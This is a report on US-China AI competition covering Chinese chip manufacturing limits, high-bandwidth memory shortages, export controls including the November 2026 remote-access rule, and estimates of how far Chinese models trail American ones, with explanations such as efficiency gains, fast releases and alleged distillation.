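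Japan's attack in 1941 also suggests that export controls can provoke the country they target. The American oil embargo was supposed to restrain Japan, but it gave Japanese commanders a reason to fight before their fuel ran out. Losing access to the newest AI processors would not immobilize an army as losing oil would. But if Brands and Beckley are right about how declining powers behave, restrictions that slow China's rise could make it more dangerous in the short run. Campbell and Doshi's argument gives less reason to worry, since a government that expects to grow stronger can wait.

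### How much can a few cases prove?

Scientific leadership is neither necessary nor sufficient for economic leadership. The United States became the most productive economy without first leading in science, while the Soviet Union stagnated despite its excellent science. Dominating cars and memory chips is not sufficient either, since Japan did so and did not go on to dominate the world economy.

The cases are much less useful for estimating probabilities. The Soviet Union was centrally planned, heavily militarised and largely closed to foreign competition at the same time, and comparing it with other challengers cannot show which of these did the most damage. China shares some Soviet features and lacks others. With so few cases, people can make almost any explanation fit them all by choosing which features count.

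Larger datasets only partly solve this. Lind's economic results rest on 76 comparisons, but many of them cover the same countries at ten-year intervals, and data for France in 1890 add little to data for 1880. Historians also drew up the lists of great powers after seeing which countries fought and won. The "representative" Asian economy in Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues' model is an average of only three places, all of which had American military protection and open access to American technology during much of their catch-up. China now faces American export controls.

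## How tightly does the supply of chips limit Chinese AI?

China's AI companies want far more computing power than Chinese factories can supply. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies have filled part of the gap with stockpiled parts, smuggled chips and data centres rented abroad. In November 2026 the United States restricted the rentals too.

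### Designing and printing the processor

An AI chip combines one or more processors, called logic dies, with memory in the same package. Chinese companies, including Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, can design capable AI chips, but the factories available to them limit what they can design. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, made many of these dies. The 2026 model, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because it now depends more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which has difficulty making large dies. The 950 performs about half as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

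SMIC's main handicap is in lithography, the printing of circuits. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finest pattern it can print in one exposure depends mostly on the wavelength of the light:

*half the distance between lines = k × wavelength ÷ lens aperture*

The closest line spacing that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light, the lens's aperture (how wide a cone of light it can gather) and a process factor, k, which is about 0.28 in the best factories. SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of at most 1.35, so it can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. The tightest wiring on a "7-nanometre" chip is around 40 nanometres apart (the "7" is a marketing label). Extreme ultraviolet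 (EUV) lithography uses 13.5-nanometre light and can print such wiring in one exposure.

With DUV, SMIC has to split the pattern between masks. It prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, applies a new coating and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. If the second exposure is a few nanometres out of place, some gaps become too narrow and others too wide. Another method grows thin walls on both sides of each printed line. It needs fewer exposures but adds other steps.

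Repeated exposures reduce output because they use machine time. A machine that can expose 240 wafers an hour finishes only 80 an hour if a layer needs three exposures. Extra exposures also lower the yield, the share of chips that work. If each extra exposure ruined 1% of the chips, 20 of them would ruin about 18%.

Large dies suffer most, because each one has more room for a defect:

*yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)*

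Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor. If 70% of these chips work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. By the same formula, 18% of the 910C's dies would work and 35% of the 950's. The 950's smaller die would therefore roughly double the working silicon from each wafer. Actual losses can be lower, since designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

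SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. SMIC can still increase density slightly with DUV lithography, at rising cost, but TSMC is improving too. Epoch AI's researchers expect the twofold gap to last until 2030.

SMIC got this far partly with equipment it bought legally. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), a study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues for the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, reports that some Dutch DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips may still go to China. Japan and the Netherlands have often matched American restrictions six months late or not at all, which has given Chinese companies time to order years' worth of tools.

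Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and China cannot buy them. Epoch AI expects Chinese-built machines only after 2030. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and guides it with extremely smooth mirrors in a vacuum, because glass lenses would absorb it. Even with a working prototype, China would have a lot left to do before mass production. ASML delivered its first research machines in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV only in about 2019. Chinese engineers may need less time because they already know that the method works.

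### Memory, packaging and software

A processor is idle while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking memory dies and connecting the stack to the processor through thousands of tiny wires. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only now starting to make HBM in quantity, and Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best.

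Huawei has split the Ascend 950 into two versions to save scarce HBM. An AI model first processes a user's whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates its answer one token at a time, fetching its parameters from memory for each one. The 950PR is for processing prompts and uses slower memory, similar to that in phones, which CXMT can supply in volume. The 950DT is for generating answers and uses HBM with two and a half times the bandwidth.

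China is relatively strong in packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one device. Chinese companies have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and can still import many of the tools. Huawei's plans depend on packaging. The company aims to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, up to the Ascend 970 in late 2028, but SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about 20%. That leaves a further improvement of about 3.3 times, most of which has to come from putting more silicon into each package. Mistakes in large packages are expensive, because one bad connection can waste several good dies.

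Huawei's long-term plan is to stack one logic die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. If 70% of its phone processor dies work, about half of the two-die stacks will contain two good dies, compared with only about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei is therefore starting with phones and does not expect an Ascend chip with stacked logic until 2030. Nvidia plans to stack much denser dies in 2028.

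Software determines how much of a chip's rated performance users get. Developers have spent years adapting their programs to Nvidia's CUDA software and reporting its faults. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. This weakness may be the easiest to fix, because Chinese AI companies that cannot get Nvidia chips have a strong reason to help improve CANN.

### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI compares the two companies' output by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's performance in H100-equivalents. It estimated Huawei's production from the memory available for each chip model. In the table, the values per chip come from Huawei's specifications, except for the 910C's, which is calculated from the total.

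| Chip | Source of memory | Number | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 0.38 million |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | About 0.8 | 0.34 million |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 0.12 million |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 0.04 million |
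| All Huawei | | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 0.88 million |

Measured by computing performance, Huawei's chip output will be about 3.8% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, 3.9 times Huawei's 1.5 million. Nvidia's chips will average 3.9 H100-equivalents each, about 6.6 times Huawei's 0.59. Nvidia's total output will therefore be 23 million H100-equivalents, about 26 times Huawei's.

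The figures for smuggled memory are very uncertain. Epoch AI's researchers inferred them from unusual jumps in the sales of two distributors that allegedly ship HBM to China. The H100-equivalent is also based on rated performance and excludes memory and software, so Huawei's disadvantage in practice is probably larger than it suggests. The comparison covers only two companies, leaving out other chipmakers such as Cambricon in China and Google in the United States.

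### Projections to 2030

Huawei will probably have used up its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of 2026, so Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. Epoch AI splits the gap between the companies into differences in how much usable HBM they have and how much compute they pair with each gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
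|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

By 2028 Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Counting only chips made with Chinese HBM, Huawei's share would double from about 0.5% to 1%. The earlier share is almost 4% if foreign and slower memory is included, but that figure is not comparable with the 1% for 2028, which excludes both. Huawei's memory supply would improve quickly, while its processors would fall further behind.

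The most important assumption is that Huawei has no other memory, but half of its 2026 chips use no HBM. If it made another 750,000 such chips in 2028, with the performance it plans for that year's model, its share would rise to a little under 2%. Huawei's published plans include no chips without HBM after the 950PR, though it could change those plans. If it smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could buy in China, which would cost more than $40 billion, its share would still be only about 11%.

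Much also depends on CXMT, which would have to raise its monthly HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Epoch AI's researchers assume that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 but 65% in 2028, because other Chinese chip designers will compete for it. They are unsure how powerful Nvidia's 2028 chips will be and how much memory each will carry. Even at the extremes of their ranges, Nvidia leads by a factor of more than 20.

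They offer only a rough calculation for 2030. If China's HBM capacity grew 18-fold from the end of 2026, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, up to 20 times its 2026 output. That would be enough for many uses that are not possible now, but it would equal only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia should produce in 2028, and Nvidia's output will probably grow further by 2030.

### Memory or manufacturing?

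Analysts disagree about which shortage most limits Chinese chip production. Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that it was high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, while the available logic dies would have been enough for more than 5 million. They also noted that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax its limits on HBM but had not asked for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This suggests that memory was the more pressing shortage, although Beijing may also have chosen its request based on what it thought it could get.

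Some trade reports from 2026 point to SMIC's limited capacity instead. In July, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) called it a more immediate constraint than design. In November, *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cited Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the bank Maybank, as saying that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

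A rough calculation suggests that memory limits Huawei, at least, more than the supply of processor dies does. A standard wafer has room for about 140 of the Ascend 950's dies. If 35% of them work, one wafer supplies about 25 chips, at two dies per chip. The 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would then need about 43,000 wafers, or roughly 4,500 a month after allowing for losses in packaging. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have 60,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity in 2026, not counting Huawei's own factories, so Ascend chips would need less than a tenth of SMIC's capacity.

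Full factories are consistent with this. SMIC's advanced lines also make phone processors, which are small, have better yields and earn more per wafer. The 98% figure probably also covers SMIC's many older factories, which cannot make AI chips. A small designer without Huawei's political influence may well have to wait for wafers, even while Huawei is waiting for memory.

Huawei can also change which input limits its production, and has already done so once. Patel and colleagues thought it could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Their forecast for Chinese HBM was close, but Huawei now seems likely to make 1.5 million chips, half of them with the slower memory and so not limited by HBM. If Huawei makes many more of these, or pairs more silicon with each gigabyte of HBM, SMIC's capacity will matter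 more.

### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks so that they work almost as a single machine, while Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips in one rack. A larger Huawei system, with 8,192 chips, is due at the end of 2026. Its theoretical performance equals that of about 4,100 H100s.

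In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to every other chip at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot do this with thousands of chips, so it connects them in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in total. Neighbouring chips exchange data quickly, but distant chips have to share links that can become congested. Good software can keep most of the traffic local, so Huawei's hardware strategy depends on its weaker software. Huawei has not published the network figures that outsiders need to judge how well the system works.

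Linking chips also does not increase their number. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

The best evidence of how well Ascend chips perform comes from companies that have tried to use them. In 2025, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

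DeepSeek now uses Huawei's chips more, though perhaps for easier work. In a transcript leaked in July 2026, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) found this ratio reasonable for serving users, which depends heavily on memory. It estimated that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three to five Huawei Ascend chips when serving users, but of eight to ten in training, which needs more arithmetic and constant communication between chips. The 16,000 chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current users and much of the later refinement of its models, but they are not evidence that DeepSeek used Huawei hardware for the first and most expensive stage of training its V4 model.

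Meituan, the delivery company, did that stage on Chinese chips in 2026, when it trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. The model uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham infers from the chips' small memory that they were probably Huawei's older 910B, and estimates that the run took about 33 days. R2's failure therefore does not prove that Chinese hardware cannot train large models. Meituan has not said how much computing time it lost to faults. DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading developer, still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

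### Stockpiles, smuggling and the H200

Huawei has relied on foreign parts for much of its production. Patel and colleagues report that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of the export controls. Chinese buyers also acquired 13 million stacks of HBM. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the HBM restrictions and their enforcement, so the advance notice evidently helped buyers prepare.

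Companies have also smuggled finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country, and three-quarters of what Huawei will make in 2026. Trade records offer some support for this, as China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

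Washington has also allowed some sales. In January 2026 it dropped its presumption against licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which has about the same processing power as an H100 but more memory. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires officials to judge each application separately. One condition in the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States.

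Few H200s seem to have reached China under this policy, partly because the Chinese government chose to hold them back, which contributed to the country's shortage of chips. According to Kok and colleagues, Chinese officials withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong and urged companies to use Chinese chips. That shipment alone would have equalled about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. Nvidia later stopped shipping H200s to China, even though it held some American licences.

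Counting all these sources, China has about 10% of the AI compute installed worldwide since 2022, and the United States has 72%, according to Epoch AI. That gap is much smaller than the one between Huawei's output and Nvidia's, mainly because China also has many Nvidia chips. Epoch counts chips by location, so its figure for China leaves out those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### Renting abroad

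Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. If the other 70% corresponds to China's 10% of world compute, Chinese companies have had access to about 14% of the world total. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected Chinese companies' overseas capacity to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. That increase would have been twice Huawei's 2026 output.

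Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips because American officials did not regard renting as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this position on cloud computing in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. But it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company that had bought them legally.

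Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule change of 19 November 2026 as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had left the job and returned on 23 November.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains three main restrictions. The first requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. The second requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion to China. American companies operating there are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments.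 The third makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to use foreign factories. A factory must already presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip, and the bureau has given these designers fewer ways to prove otherwise.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A company could use that many to adapt an existing model or serve a modest number of users, but training a model like LongCat 2.0 on them would take more than a year.

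The threshold applies to linked sites together, so a data centre operator cannot avoid it by dividing the work between them. The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for other customers and later rents to Chinese ones. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The bureau threatens penalties, including import restrictions, for countries that tolerate evasion.

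The first effects are mostly warnings and delays. Kok and colleagues report that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors the company might need longer to develop a future version of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Alibaba's chief executive said it might lower its long-term target for expanding data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and at least two makers of Nvidia servers suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. Ho expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they own little hardware and may have to rent from larger rivals. It is too early to measure the damage, and the bureau may still grant licences.

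### Do the controls slow China or speed up its self-reliance?

Patel and colleagues think the controls work. By their estimate, Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips in 2026 if it had been able to buy enough HBM. The estimate probably overstates the effect of the HBM restrictions, since Huawei found other memory for some of its chips, and SMIC might not have been able to manufacture that many. But if SMIC was the real limit, part of the shortfall was due to the controls on lithography machines instead. Epoch AI's researchers conclude that the controls have made it harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei to compete with Nvidia, but haven't stopped it.

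Others expect the controls to speed up the independence they are meant to prevent. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) cites a Chinese brokerage's report that leading AI developers plan to adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster because of the November rule. Shares in Huawei's suppliers rose sharply. Some investors expect monthly production of the newest Ascends to exceed 100,000 or even reach several hundred thousand. The lower figure would not be a big change, since Huawei is already on course to average 125,000 Ascends of all kinds a month in 2026. The higher figure would require a lot of memory, and nobody has yet shown where Huawei would get it.

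Cunningham takes a third view, that the restrictions raise Chinese developers' costs and shape how they design their models, but increasingly do not determine whether they can build them. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) reports that many experts expect the new rules to hurt in the short term and give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips.

US controls on finished chips send customers to Chinese chipmakers, but controls on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) make it harder for those chipmakers to meet the demand. Extra demand helped when few companies wanted Huawei's chips, but it will do little to increase production if buyers already wait a year for them.

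Demand can still help in slower ways. More users will find more faults in Huawei's software. Guaranteed sales also make it easier to pay for factories. ByteDance, for example, has agreed to buy $7 billion of memory from CXMT, whose shares rose by nearly 500% on their first day of trading in 2026. The national chip fund, despite its corruption scandal, had already put $2 billion into the company. Restrictions on tools also create a market for Chinese toolmakers, though their hardest product, the EUV machine, is probably years away.

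It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the American restrictions. Beijing set ambitious targets for Chinese chips in 2015, well before the main restrictions began. But Chinese companies kept buying foreign chips while they could, and the restrictions did more than any plan to persuade them that those supplies could be cut off. The controls have therefore probably left China with much less compute in the 2020s but improved its chipmakers' prospects in the 2030s. American officials who expect the most important advances in AI to come soon may think that trade-off worthwhile. Beijing seems to have accepted a similar one, giving up compute now to strengthen its chipmakers later, when it kept out 600,000 H200s that its AI companies could have used at once.

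## How have Chinese AI developers stayed close to the leaders?

China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and its companies earn far less from AI than American companies do. Yet the best Chinese models are usually only months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, matches an American model from early September on one index that combines many tests.

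### How large is the gap?

Researchers usually measure the gap in time. They test a Chinese model on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), find the first American model that scored as well, and count the days between their releases. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

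Other estimates compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, with closed models, which are available only through a service the developer controls. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and most of the best closed ones are American, so this is a rough substitute for comparing the two countries. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the gap at about three months in early December.

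Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. For closed models, this length doubles about every 5.5 months. Mozilla, which promotes open software, estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind. At that rate, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can, for example 12 hours rather than about seven.

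American officials found larger gaps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April and put it about eight months behind the leaders. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the June model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, matched an OpenAI model from six months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, places Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity.

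| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | 8 months |
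| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity only | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement about how far Chinese models lag is only about which dates to compare. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*) and released its weights on 4 November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach the same score, came out on 1 September. The lag was therefore 52 days when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, 64 days when it released the weights, and 93 days if counted to 3 December.

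Small differences in score can also produce large differences in estimated lag, because companies release new models only every few months. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index that Raschka uses. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which a closed model had already reached in June. Those 14 points are the difference between a lag of three months and one of six. Ergo's result also suggests that compute doesn't explain everything, since Amazon owns far more AI chips than Moonshot, although it may have used few of them on Ergo.

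The choice of tests matters more. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its own tests before seeing the results, and included some that developers could not have seen.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (public) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
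| Abstract puzzles (not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

CAISI combines such results by giving each model a score for ability and each task a score for difficulty:

*odds of solving a task = 10^((model's score − task's difficulty) ÷ 400)*

V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high as V4 Pro's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4 Pro should solve it about 7% of the time.

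*How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or on very similar ones. The public tests are also easier for today's models, and a mathematics test on which every model scores 96% cannot show which is better. Private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

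The gap between the top American and Chinese models looks smallest in users' votes. The website Arena shows people two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* found only a narrow gap in these votes. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's ranking for designing web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, concluded that China had caught up.

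A week after K3's launch, British and American officials published a much less flattering result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a second test, on 41 flaws in browser software, the best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases and K3 in none. Visitors to Arena can easily see which of two web pages looks better, but few set tasks that would take an expert 20 hours. Their votes therefore measure how pleasant a model is for ordinary use better than they measure the limits of its abilities.

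*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, estimated that these models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on attacks with many steps, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

The gap in performance can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If American models start improving twice as fast, a model three months behind is twice as far behind in performance. Something like this may have happened in late 2026. On another popular index, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by three points in September, by Mozilla's count, but K3.1 Pro trailed by 11 or 12 points in December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Changes to the index may explain part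 of the increase.

### Getting more from each chip

Even the larger estimates are puzzling, because some Chinese models come from very small training runs. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but they exceed those for the Chinese models by more than ordinary errors could explain.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|
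| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 137 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored within five points of GPT-5 using about one-sixteenth of the compute, and within about two points of Grok 4 using less than one-hundredth.

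DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 explains some of the savings. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It divides most of its parameters into groups called experts, and a small part of the model selects a few experts for each token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as many. The real saving is smaller, because a model that used all 671 billion parameters would have performed better.

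DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for its V3 model with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and let a chip calculate up to twice as fast. V3 also compresses the data about earlier text that a model must hold in memory while it writes an answer. Saving memory is especially useful in China, where high-bandwidth memory is scarce.

The whole training run for DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower connections between chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. This covers only chip rental for the training run, though many people took it to be the cost of developing V3. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out salaries.

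Chinese developers have kept finding ways to train models with less compute. In experiments that Moonshot published in 2026, a new way of passing information between a model's layers gave the same performance with 20% less training compute. One such saving is small against a sixteenfold gap in compute, but five would compound to cut the compute needed by two-thirds.

Efficiency alone cannot explain why Chinese developers keep up, because American companies can read the same reports. If everyone adopts a method that halves the compute needed for training, a company with ten times the chips still has ten times the effective compute. A better design helps the smaller company catch up only until its rivals adopt it, unless the larger company's extra compute brings only small gains.

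### The advantages of following

A follower also needs less compute than a leader because it knows what is possible. The leader has to test many ideas that fail. Once it releases a model, competitors know that at least one approach worked, and they often have a good idea which one. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, without publishing the method. DeepSeek developed its own method and released R1 in January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview by Raschka's measure.

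Chinese developers also learn from one another. DeepSeek published the weights and design of its V3 model, and Moonshot based the design of its K2 model closely on V3's. Moonshot could then use its limited compute on improvements instead of repeating DeepSeek's experiments.

Publishing weights has commercial advantages too. Axios notes that companies and governments can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own systems. This suits a developer with few chips, because its customers supply the computing power. But anyone else can sell access to the model, so the developer loses some of the revenue. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, writes in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) that he usually runs such models through American hosting companies.

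Lambert attributes much of Z.ai's recent progress to post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model already trained on a large body of text. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai gave it many more practice tasks, such as programming problems, and rewarded it for solving them. That let the company release a much better model two months later. Lambert has also heard from several sources that American data companies sell these practice tasks to Chinese developers. If so, Chinese companies can buy some of the same training material that American ones use, though he is unsure how large the trade is.

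Lambert thinks release speed is probably the largest factor. OpenAI and Anthropic often spend months testing a finished model, while Z.ai probably takes days. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in June and releases it at once. The measured gap is two months, but the Chinese company is five months behind. This is plausible, but outsiders rarely know when a company finished a model, so they cannot check how much faster releases narrow the measured gap.

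### Distillation

Many Americans prefer the explanation that Chinese companies copy American models through distillation. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, so it doesn't need access to the stronger model's parameters. Companies routinely distill their own models, but American developers forbid competitors from using their models this way.

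In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, or training its own model on the outputs, according to the news site The Decoder. The Decoder adds that the weak cybersecurity results of Moonshot's K3 model support the accusation. A distilled model would have few answers to learn from in an area where the original often refuses to respond. But K3 could also have done poorly because Moonshot neglected cybersecurity.

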